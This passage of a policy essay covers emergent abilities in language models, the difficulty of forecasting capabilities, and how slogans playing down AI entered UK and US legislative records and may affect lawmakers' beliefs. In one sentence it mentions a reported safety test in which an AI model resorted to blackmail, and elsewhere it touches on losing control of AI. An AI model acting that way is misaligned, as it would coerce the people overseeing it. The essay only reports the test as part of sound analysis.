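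People began using the "mirage" version as reassurance within days of the paper's release. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the researchers' university, quoted Schaeffer on artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had analysed existing models and made no forecasts about future ones. The education company deeplearning.ai published a letter, *Why science fiction scenarios of AI's emergent behavior are likely to remain fictional*, that also cited the paper. Its writer was sure that people would see trouble "coming from far away" and have plenty of time to stop it.

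The claim also reached Congress. According to CSET, the House Science Committee wrote that the research on emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Schaeffer and his co-authors had warned against this reading in their section on limitations, where they wrote that they were not claiming that language models "cannot display emergent abilities", only that some of the reported ones appeared to be mirages.

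Lu's co-author Tayyar Madabushi gave the most direct advice on legislation of anyone in the dispute, saying in the Bath press release that it would be "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats". The policy blog that carried the later defence described Tayyar Madabushi as a contributor to the research behind the Bletchley discussions. The summit paper itself cites Lu's paper in a footnote alongside two others, on the point about rules of thumb.

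### Attempts to forecast abilities

If sudden jumps in ability come only from how tests are scored, better scoring should make new abilities predictable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this with six other researchers in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. They found that prediction was harder than the scoring explanation implied.

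They found that the trouble comes from the wrong answers. More training fairly reliably raises the probability that a model gives to the right answer, but its score also depends on how much probability it gives to each alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra 10% and Sydney 8%. A larger model gives Canberra 20% and Sydney 25%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model did.

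On one science test, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer rose closely in step with training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers measured the probability relative to the other answer choices. Switching to the Brier score, one of the smooth measures from the "mirage" paper, did not restore the lost predictability.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. Irregular patterns on the other tasks included sudden jumps, scores that fell as models got better at predicting text, scores that rose and then fell, and no trend. The pattern could also change with the set-up. Scores on the CommonsenseQA test rose and then fell in one project's data but improved smoothly in another's, where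 the researchers had offered a different number of answers. The paper drew on only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues expected that better techniques might make forecasts more reliable.

Some better forecasting techniques arrived in 2026. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models a solution written by an expert and measured how well they predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps, much as a student may follow a proof before being able to write one. Using measurements from early in a training run, the method predicted accuracy after up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods. That range is useful, since training PaLM took only about eight times as much computation as training GPT-3.

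Other researchers look for warning signs inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed five small public models as they learned to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. A part of the network that tracks the preceding token strengthened at one saved stage of training, and the copying ability rose abruptly at a later one. GPT-3 is more than 400 times larger than the largest of these models, and copying is a far simpler skill than hacking. The smallest model also partly lost the mechanism behind copying later in training, so a test at one stage can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities at the next.

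Both methods work only if researchers already know which ability to look for. Patel and colleagues' method needs a worked solution to the task, and a warning sign is useful only after researchers have linked it to a skill. As CSET puts it, nobody can predict capabilities that they "didn't think to measure in the first place". Even on familiar tests, experts in a forecasting competition that began in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do a year later, though their next set of forecasts was much more accurate.

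### What this means for tests before release

If developers could reliably forecast dangerous abilities, a law could require them to prepare safeguards before training a model. Since they can't, regulators have to rely on tests of the finished model. The dispute over emergence doesn't weaken the case for such tests. If some jumps are real, a safe result for last year's model is weak evidence that this year's is safe. If the jumps come from how tests are scored, a test that records only complete successes can still miss an approaching danger.

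Requiring tests only above a certain amount of training computation is also risky. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM outperformed larger models, and post-training can change what a model can do without changing the computation used for its first stage of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies that found large differences in performance among models trained with similar amounts of computation. A threshold may still be a practical way to decide which developers to examine first, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of danger.

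A single test before release may not be enough either. CSET notes that people can greatly improve a trained model's results in mathematics just by asking it to think step by step. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can rarely rule one out, because a better prompt may bring it out. A rule that requires testing before release would therefore need to specify when developers must test again, for instance after more post-training or when they connect the model to new tools. Repeated testing requires a lasting institution. In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte planned a bill to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on evaluations, permanent, MeriTalk reported.

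The rule would also need to specify what testers must report. Suppose they ask a model to carry out the ten-step cyberattack 20 times, and it never succeeds. A model with a 70% chance of completing each step would fail all 20 times more often than not. A successor with a 90% chance at each step would complete about seven attacks in 20. A report that includes only "no successful attacks" would not warn a legislator of this, but the success rate for each step would.

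## How the slogans entered parliamentary and congressional records

The House Science Committee wrote that research had "debunked" emergent abilities, although Schaeffer and his co-authors had warned against that reading. Finding out how such a sentence gets into an official document requires both the committee's text and the evidence it received. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published both for its inquiry into large language models, so readers can trace some statements from a witness to the report and then to a debate.

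The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models ran from 7 July 2023 to 21 November 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* page. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and took advice from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. It published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. The report's chapter on how the models work was meant to "distinguish hype from reality".

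### Two accounts of what a model is

At the first hearing, on 12 September 2023, the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, to describe a large language model. Lawrence said that these models reconstruct human thinking by trying to reconstruct human language, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He called the result a "human analogue machine" and compared it to the MONIAC, a device in the Science Museum that imitates the British economy with water flowing between tanks. He also warned that people expect computers to be right because computers run on logic, but a system that has learned from human data will make mistakes.

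Another witness, Ben Brooks of the company Stability AI, said that models don't store the text they analyse but build up a body of knowledge that they can apply to new tasks. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, called it "a bit of a trap" to think that language models are useful only for language, since researchers had also used them to operate software tools and model proteins. When Lord Hall asked what was hype and what was reality, Hogarth said that if he had to choose, he would call the models underhyped.

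Ten weeks later the committee heard a more modest account of AI from Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind appeared in the same session. Lord Kamall, who remembered writing programs that followed explicit logic, asked why a language model makes up an answer instead of replying "I don't know".

Andrulis replied that the models are "not truth machines" but "pattern learners" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023, transcript of 21 November). He said that training teaches them to complete text according to patterns in language and has nothing to do with truth. A model that hallucinates, stating something plausible but false, is therefore doing what its makers trained it to do. He added that the patterns are powerful enough to give "the impression of reasoning, although the systems themselves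 cannot reason".

The first part of this answer fairly describes the first stage of training but leaves out post-training, which can reward correct answers. The claim about reasoning doesn't follow from how models are trained, and Andrulis offered no test results to support it. Later in the same session, when asked about warning signs of danger, he said models had "surprised us in the past" by doing things that some of the best researchers had thought impossible. Anyone who noted down only his answer to Kamall would have missed this.

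Andrulis also had a product that fitted his explanation, and he presented it as a remedy. Aleph Alpha had developed a way to show users which patterns lay behind an answer and whether any information contradicted it. Ghahramani's answer to the same question was harder to turn into a slogan. He called hallucination a complex problem, pointed out that people sometimes disagree about the facts too, and described Google's efforts to link answers to sources that users could check.

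### From Andrulis to Lord Kamall

The committee paraphrased Andrulis's explanation, citing his answer to Kamall in a footnote. It wrote that language models are "at present, structurally designed around probability and plausibility", not around producing accurate statements about the world, and that this was "partly responsible" for hallucinations.

The phrase "probability and plausibility" was the committee's. Its version is more careful than his because it added "at present" and "partly" and left out the claim that models can't reason. In its next paragraph, the committee said that models can nevertheless perform "a surprisingly wide range of economically useful tasks". The claim grew weaker when the committee rewrote it, whereas claims in the medical research on press releases and news stories mostly grew stronger as people rewrote them.

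The explanation changed again when the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, a year after Andrulis testified. Kamall explained, in words close to the committee's, that models learn relationships between pieces of data and use them to predict sequences. But he gave a different reason for hallucinations, saying they happen because the model's source data was incorrect.

Incorrect data is one cause of false answers, but Andrulis and the committee had described a different one. A model trained only on true sentences could still produce a false one. For example, if someone asks it for an obscure poet's birthday, a made-up date may be a more likely continuation than an admission of ignorance. The difference matters because a lawmaker who blames the data may expect cleaner data to solve the problem.

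| | Andrulis, November 2023 | Committee's report, February 2024 | Kamall, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What models do | Learn patterns of language and complete text | Learn relationships between pieces of data and predict sequences | The same, in similar words |
| Why they state falsehoods | Training has nothing to do with truth | Partly because their design favours plausibility over accuracy | Their source data was incorrect |
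| What they lack | The ability to reason | Reliability, including on tasks with several steps | Real knowledge or intelligence |
| What people should do | Take responsibility, with help from tools that show the evidence | Wait before using them in critical infrastructure or the legal system | Be careful with automated decisions |

The strongest statement in Kamall's speech, that a model has "no real knowledge or intelligence", came from an unnamed expert, not from the committee's explanation. It resembles what Andrulis had told Kamall about reasoning, but the record does not show whether the two are connected.

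Kamall used the description to argue for caution, and did not conclude that language models are too simple to be dangerous. He thought a poor automated decision in healthcare could kill people, and suggested having a human on site to take over when something goes wrong. Later in the speech, he asked the minister about the mandatory safety tests that witnesses had suggested for high-risk models.

Other peers in the same debate gave a more up-to-date account than Kamall of what models could do. Baroness Stowell said that models had made huge advances in maths and reasoning within a few months. Lord Tarassenko, a director of a healthcare AI company, spoke a quarter of an hour after Kamall and described new techniques that encourage models to reason in a structured way. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, therefore contains quotations from the same afternoon that support either view of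 the technology.

### The claim that the black box problem was "resolved"

Andrulis had simplified something broadly true about training. The committee also received a false statement about AI research from Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The statement concerned the "black box" problem, which is that people can see a model's inputs and outputs but can't fully trace the reasons in between.

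*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes the sentence in full. The firm acknowledged that advocates of AI safety rules often mention black boxes, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not specify the advances, but added that they ensured "the integrity of open-source code models", a useful claim for opponents of restrictions on models that anyone can download.

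Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, shows what a real solution would look like. Its engineers could have explained every number inside it, because they had put each one there for a reason. They could also have predicted, with some confidence, how changing a number would change its play. In a language model, training sets the numbers, and researchers then have to work out what they do.

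This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and it had made progress by 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that for decades most people thought seeing inside these models was impossible, and that Chris Olah was one of the first to attempt it systematically. Andreessen Horowitz may have had such research in mind, but the research had shown only that the problem wasn't hopeless and was still a long way from solving it.

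Work done after the firm's claim shows how much remained to be done. In 2024 the research lab Transluce demonstrated a tool on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which wrongly ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the strongest activity inside the model was of a kind associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

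The reference to open-source code suggests that the mistake may also have come from treating language models like ordinary software, where an expert who can read the code can often find out why a program behaves as it does. Anyone who downloads an open model can read all its numbers, but as Russell had told the US Senate that July, engineers can inspect every number in a language model without understanding what happens inside it. Openness is still valuable because it lets more people study the models.

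Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. "It's not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation," he said. Nanda had no obvious reason to play down progress in his own field. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he still called models "mysterious black boxes".

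### The same sentence in Washington

The sentence reached the House of Lords. According to If Anyone Builds It, Andreessen Horowitz had already used it in a 2023 letter to President Biden. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, signed the letter, as did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim at a bipartisan Senate forum.

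Carmack later said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado, when pressed, acknowledged that the statement wasn't true. The website reported no known case of the firm or any signatory contacting either government to correct the record. Strong opponents of the firm's position wrote the website, but the admissions came from people who had made or signed the claim.

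Judging by his admission, Carmack supported the letter's general message without checking this sentence. A signature on such a letter can be poor evidence that its facts are right, even when it is good evidence of what the signer wants. But a president's staff could reasonably take a list of famous names as a sign that experts had checked the contents, and LeCun's name in particular would have carried weight on a technical question.

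### What the committee did with the submission

The Communications and Digital Committee did not adopt the claim. It wrote that people typically describe a model's process for reaching an answer as a black box because it isn't always possible to trace how an input leads to an output, "though efforts are underway" to improve this. In three other passages, it said that black-box processes were one reason for doubt about how soon to use models in high-stakes settings, that they could make a sudden failure in a power or water system extremely hard to fix, and that they made it difficult to check models for bias.

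Yet at least seven of the committee's footnotes cite Andreessen Horowitz. Several concern competition, such as the risk that large AI companies might use regulation to protect themselves from smaller rivals. An investment firm is a reasonable source for that argument, although it has an interest in the outcome. The committee also wrote that several stakeholders thought concern about existential risk was distracting people from limited but more immediate risks. The footnote names two sources, the lawyer Arnav Joshi and Andreessen Horowitz.

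The committee was reporting an opinion, and a firm can be wrong about interpretability while sincerely believing that existential risk is a distraction, so there is no contradiction. But the two statements are related. If researchers really could trace a model's reasons, they would be much better placed to notice a model pursuing harmful goals, and there would be less cause to worry about losing control of it. Readers of the footnote could have judged the opinion better if they had known that the same submission contained a false reassurance about interpretability.

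The committee also had better evidence on existential risk. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, told it he did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Russell said language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He thought they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, but he couldn't rule out researchers fixing this within 20 years. The committee quoted both parts of his answer.

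The committee left some of its caveats out of the executive summary. In its seven paragraphs on existential risk, it called the subject "highly disputed", found no consensus on the long-term likelihood, and described the chance as remote but not zero. It also forecast when such risks might arise. In the summary, it called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", a word that doesn't appear in those seven paragraphs.

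In an update to Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* on the day of publication, an investor who had given evidence to the inquiry described the report as a call for the government to "reject the safety panic". The committee had complained that ministers were too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, but it had also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and said it would be naive to rely on a few companies' voluntary promises.

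The committee represented "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" more accurately. It cited the paper twice in its discussion of social risks, once for a list that included inequality, environmental harm and loss of privacy, and once for the point that training data is likely to contain bias. These are among the paper's main subjects. The committee did not cite the paper when explaining how models work or discussing existential risk, so the phrase "stochastic parrots" appears in the committee's text only as part of the paper's title.

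### The phrases in other hearings

In 2023, witnesses in the United States used some of the best-known phrases for playing down AI, or close variants of them. The table lists these examples beside those from the Lords.

| Wording | Who and where | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "auto-complete" | Altman, US Senate, May 2023 | To explain how models work |
| Prediction of the next word | Russell, US Senate, July 2023 | To argue that models may pick up goals from human writing |
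| "stochastic parrots" | Russell, US Senate, July 2023 | To describe one of two opposing views, without endorsing either |
| A likely next word, as ChatGPT's "only task" | Bender, US House, October 2023 | To argue that people misread the output and fear fantasy scenarios |
| "pattern learners" | Andrulis, House of Lords, November 2023 | To explain hallucinations |
| "Stochastic Parrots", as a title | Lords committee's report, February 2024 | To support statements about social harms |

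These examples are not the result of a full search of Hansard or US hearing records. They show that the phrases reached lawmakers, but not how often or which one lawmakers heard most. All but one came from a witness and none from a lawmaker's speech or question, though a wider search might find many from lawmakers. An MP or peer may have said "stochastic parrot", even though it appears on the British side of the table only as a title.

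Even so, the examples show that the same description can support opposite conclusions, as next-word prediction did for Bender and Russell. Counting mentions of "next word" would put the two witnesses in the same group, so a researcher has to read the rest of the testimony to find out what each used the phrase to argue.

A search for exact phrases would also miss a lot. Andrulis's answer, the committee's paragraph about plausibility and Kamall's speech all concern the same idea, but none contains "stochastic parrot", "autocomplete", "next word" or "pattern matching". A search for "autocomplete" could miss Altman's hyphenated "auto-complete". Ghahramani told the Lords about "autosuggestion" in Gmail, but he was listing products that used Google's technology, not making a claim about its limits.

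A match in the record would not always show that a lawmaker had seen the slogan. For example, a phrase in the middle of the very long outside report printed with the May 2023 Senate hearing is officially part of the record, but senators may never have read it. Transcripts also miss slogans that lawmakers hear informally, such as in an office or a corridor.

Lawmakers may also remember a phrase without its meaning. Baroness Featherstone, a member of the Lords committee, recalled in the debate that there had been "esoteric discussions" about who owns the copyright when something new takes shape "in a black box—or maybe it was a sandbox, I cannot remember". A sandbox is something different, a closed environment for testing software. She was joking at her own expense, and her argument that AI companies should pay creators for their work didn't depend on the difference. Someone searching the record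 for "black box" would still find the remark and might count it as a statement about interpretability.

### How the routes compare

Expert witnesses have to answer questions in public, which can bring out caveats. When Kamall asked Andrulis whether a model could learn to say "I don't know", Andrulis said it was possible but "a bit of a hack". But questioning only helps if someone notices which claims to question. Kamall did not ask Andrulis how he knew that the systems cannot reason, and moved on to how companies might reduce hallucinations.

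A written submission gets follow-up questions only if the committee decides to ask them. The committee could have tested Andreessen Horowitz's claim just by asking which advances had resolved the black box problem. It knew enough to be suspicious, since it had written the opposite in its own account of black boxes. Written submissions are, however, easier to quote accurately than speech. The firm's exact words are on Parliament's website under its name, so Nanda and others could quote and reject them.

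Claims that lawmakers pick up from their own reading and conversations are the hardest to check. Kamall's expert is anonymous, so no one can look up the reasons behind the remark. In Congress, Dunn took his account of Anthropic's blackmail test from Clark's newsletter, but Clark was the witness and could have corrected it on the spot. Lord Strasburger, who was not on the Lords committee, told the House about a private conversation in Parliament with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton warned him that humans might lose control of AI and, when asked for the good news, replied, "It's a good time to be 76." Hinton's concerns are well known, so other people can find his reasons.

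A committee's own text is different because members and ministers keep using it. Kamall's description of how models learn, given in the debate, was nearly the same as the committee's but did not name Andrulis. People not mentioned in the footnotes can also influence such a text. Lord Griffiths, another member, recalled that Wooldridge had urged the committee at the start to keep its focus on the positive side of the technology, while accepting that it had negatives, and that he had disagreed with Wooldridge. Such advice is legitimate, and the report openly states Wooldridge's role, but there is no way to measure how the advice affected a sentence such as the one calling concerns "exaggerated".

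Lawmakers can also use the full text to recover what a summary leaves out. Strasburger counted seven paragraphs on existential risk out of 259 and thought that was too few. He directed the House to paragraph 154, where the committee had written of a "non-zero likelihood", and asked the minister what the government was doing about it.

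## Do slogans change what lawmakers believe?

Lord Kamall's remark that a language model has no real knowledge or intelligence is easy to look up. It is much harder to find out whether hearing this from an expert changed what he believed or what he argued in the debate.

People who worry about slogans that play down AI or raise alarm about it usually assume that lawmakers form their beliefs about AI from what they hear, then choose policies to fit. Another view is that lawmakers first take their position from their party, lobbyists and recent events, then adopt whichever description of AI suits it. If so, correcting a slogan would make the record more accurate but change few votes.

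### The same description with different requests

In the written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), Altman called AI models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to auto-complete. Later in the same document, he asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of ability. He left the auto-complete comparison out of his spoken opening statement, but he told the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", according to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing.

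Christina Montgomery of IBM also told the subcommittee that "AI is just a tool". She concluded that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

The third witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, had a much lower opinion of the models than Altman. He spoke of their "inherent unreliability", said they couldn't really plan, and guessed that artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away. Yet his request resembled Altman's. He wanted independent scientists to examine models before their wide release, as in a clinical trial, and suggested an international body for AI safety modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Marcus saw unreliability itself as a reason to regulate, because people were already relying on chatbots for medical advice.

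Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, reported that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous". Asked whether a federal agency should set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it." He also described the technology in grander terms than before, saying that more than 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT and that AI would be at least as big as the internet.

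| Witness | Description of AI | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Similar to auto-complete; "a tool, not a creature" | Licensing or registration, with tests before release |
| Montgomery, 2023 | "Just a tool" | Rules for risky uses, not for the technology |
| Marcus, 2023 | Unreliable and poor at planning | Independent safety evaluation before wide release |
| Altman, 2025 | At least as big as the internet | No compulsory vetting before release |

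Senators also drew different lessons from comparing AI to the internet. In 2023 Hawley thought AI might matter as much as the internet or more, and wondered whether it would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act on social media and shouldn't repeat that mistake. Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, also compared AI to the internet, but he credited Congress's light regulation of the internet in the 1990s with much of America's later growth.

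Even a very alarming sentence can fail to change what a lawmaker worries about. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment probably wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman then replied that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

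These exchanges are better evidence about witnesses than about lawmakers, since a request for regulation doesn't show what the senators who heard it came to believe. Even for witnesses, self-interest could explain opposite positions. Licensing might have suited OpenAI in 2023 because an established company could meet the conditions more easily than a small rival, and opposing compulsory vetting might have suited it in 2025 because the new administration wanted fewer rules. The fact that self-interest fits both positions therefore isn't strong evidence that it motivated them.

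### Party and events

Surveys of officials are a better test because they cover hundreds of people. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose 9 points to 84% among Democrats and 25 points to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap between the parties to 16 points.

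The officials had also become more pessimistic about AI. In 2022, 37% expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. A year later the figures were 22% and 55%.

The timing suggests that the release of ChatGPT changed many minds, but Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. Talk about AI is one of them, because the second survey ran in May and June 2023, around the time of Altman's first hearing. Within a few months, an official could have tried ChatGPT, read that it was only autocomplete and heard executives warn about it. The survey can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of what people said about it.

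Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about what AI would do, but Democrats consistently favored regulating it more. A slogan about AI's abilities can influence votes only by changing what officials believe about AI, and two officials who share those beliefs may still vote differently.

State legislators showed the same pattern in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). Given two statements to choose from, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans picked the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also placed much more importance than Democrats on listening to private companies. The survey dates from the winter of 2021–22, and only 129 of 7,355 legislative offices replied, so respondents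 may have been unusually interested in AI.

Jacobson and colleagues also describe a case where wording did seem to matter. In 2019 Idaho's legislature debated a bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first warned of racial bias, which opponents dismissed as theoretical. The sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box", and the bill eventually passed unanimously. However, the legislature had also removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, so the weakening of the bill, rather than the new wording, may explain some of the votes.

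### Experiments with legislators

A survey can't show what causes a belief, because people who hear different things about AI also differ in other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose at random who hears what. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest such experiment on AI and American lawmakers. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices.

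Each office got one of six versions of the email. Some told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly identified with face recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions gave only background on the think tank. Each of these three types had one version that stressed ethics and one that stressed economic and technological competition. The researchers counted clicks on the links and recorded who registered for or attended a webinar.

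Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the stories. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expert information. Emails that framed the issue ethically did as well as those that framed it economically. Offices in states with little experience of AI law responded more.

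A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an assistant, was curious, but not that anyone changed their mind. Yet Schiff and Schiff wrote on a London School of Economics blog that stories in the experiment were "at least as persuasive as expert information". In summarizing their own work, they presented attention as persuasion, much as press offices strengthen the claims in other people's papers.

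Nathan Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, measured beliefs in a national survey of state and local policymakers. He presented established expert findings on three policy debates, none of them about AI. Democrats were more likely to welcome the findings in some debates, and Republicans in others. Lee compared policymakers who had seen the evidence with those who hadn't, and compared the same people's answers before and after seeing it. Policymakers who saw the evidence moved towards it in both their beliefs and their policy preferences, whether or not it suited their party.

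Lee's result counts against the view that only party and interests matter. It also suggests why a slogan could influence lawmakers when an expert uses it, since lawmakers who trust experts can accept an expert's exaggeration as readily as a sound finding. But his respondents saw settled conclusions with no opposing expert, while senators who ask about AI are more likely to hear conflicting answers from experts such as Bender and Russell.

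Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested a programme called SCOPE on state legislators who sat on health committees, and on their staff. From April 2020 to March 2021, researchers emailed fact sheets about current legislative priorities to a randomly chosen group. Those legislators published 24% more social media posts containing research language about COVID-19 than the control group. Posts with technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, rose by 67%, while posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%.

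SCOPE therefore changed how legislators talked in public. Scott and colleagues did not report whether the legislators understood the research better or described it accurately. A technical term would count as research language whether a legislator used it correctly, misused it or copied it from a fact sheet.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tested whether briefings changed legislators' support for bills, as he explained in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022). In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in a southern state and briefed about 75 of them. He prepared material on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, who got a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion. For roughly every 20 legislators he briefed, one more publicly signed on as a bill's cosponsor.

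Members of that legislature shared offices. When Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he found that briefing a legislator also influenced their office mate, with an effect about 60% as large, or one extra cosponsor for every 33 office mates. The bills concerned uncontroversial matters such as scholarships for students in military training. Zelizer expects less of this influence on contested issues, where legislators already know more.

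In the same interview, Christian Fong of the University of Michigan described similar behaviour in Congress. Fong studied members who joined a committee mid-session. After a member joined, colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills voted with them about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. Few members can become experts on AI, so many probably take their view from a colleague who seems to know about it. If a slogan or a correction convinces a few trusted members, it could therefore influence many others who never heard it.

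### Human-like wording and warnings of danger

Bender and Inie want writers to stop describing AI in human terms, partly because they think such language misleads readers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on members of the American public. The researchers paid 900 people to answer questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answer more questions. They kept the responses of the 815 who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

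Four of the five groups read neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers edited these articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers asked participants who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society.

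The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for both kinds of technology, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which concerned how good AI will be at teaching. Earlier work by Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), including Bender, similarly found that human-like descriptions did not affect people's trust in AI products overall.

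The fifth group read articles on catastrophic risks from AI, including a claim that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After one sitting, these 97 people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a change than no change. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A larger Bayes factor means stronger evidence that opinions changed, but not necessarily a larger change.

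The evidence was inconclusive on whether the same text changed views about losing control of AI. The text also had little or no effect on whether people held users or developers responsible. The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers, so some of the change could have come from answering questions about AI twice. Still, the neutral articles provided a useful contrast, and Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text claims may matter more than its style.

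"The model thinks" and "the model calculates" can describe the same behaviour, and an editor can replace one with the other. "It only predicts the next word" usually implies a limit on what the model can do, so it is closer to the warnings of catastrophe than to a change of verb. The lack of effect from human-like wording therefore doesn't show that deflating slogans are harmless. It also doesn't show that repeated exposure to human-like wording has no effect, since each participant read for less than an hour.

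The loss of confidence in testing is also awkward for people who issue warnings, many of whom want governments to test AI models. A lawmaker who concludes that tests can't make AI safer may see less reason to pay for them. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about support for compulsory tests, so this is only a possibility.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
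| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state legislative offices | Stories, expert information or background | Attention: clicks and webinar sign-ups |
| Lee | State and local policymakers | Whether they saw expert findings | Belief and policy preference |
| Scott and colleagues | State legislators on health committees, and their staff | Whether they got research fact sheets | Action: public posts |
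| Zelizer, in Grossmann | About 75 state legislators | Which bills he briefed them on | Action: cosponsoring bills |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 members of the public | Human-like wording, with a separate text on danger | Belief |

None of these researchers showed lawmakers the claim that AI "only predicts the next word" and then measured what they believed. Only Schiff and Schiff studied lawmakers on the topic of AI, and they measured attention rather than beliefs. The missing experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could send half of a group of legislative staff a finding about a model with its caveats, send the other half the same finding as a slogan, and then ask everyone what that model and newer ones can do. Testers already know many of the right answers, so the experiment could show whether the slogan made staff less accurate as well as whether it changed their views.

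Until somebody does this, the best guess comes from combining Lee's result with that of Hou and colleagues. Officials move towards what experts tell them, and readers respond to the substance of a text. A slogan from a respected scientist that plays down AI would therefore probably lower a lawmaker's estimate of what AI can do, at least for a while. Whether the effect would last through a week of using a good chatbot is unknown.

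### What people in Washington say they believe

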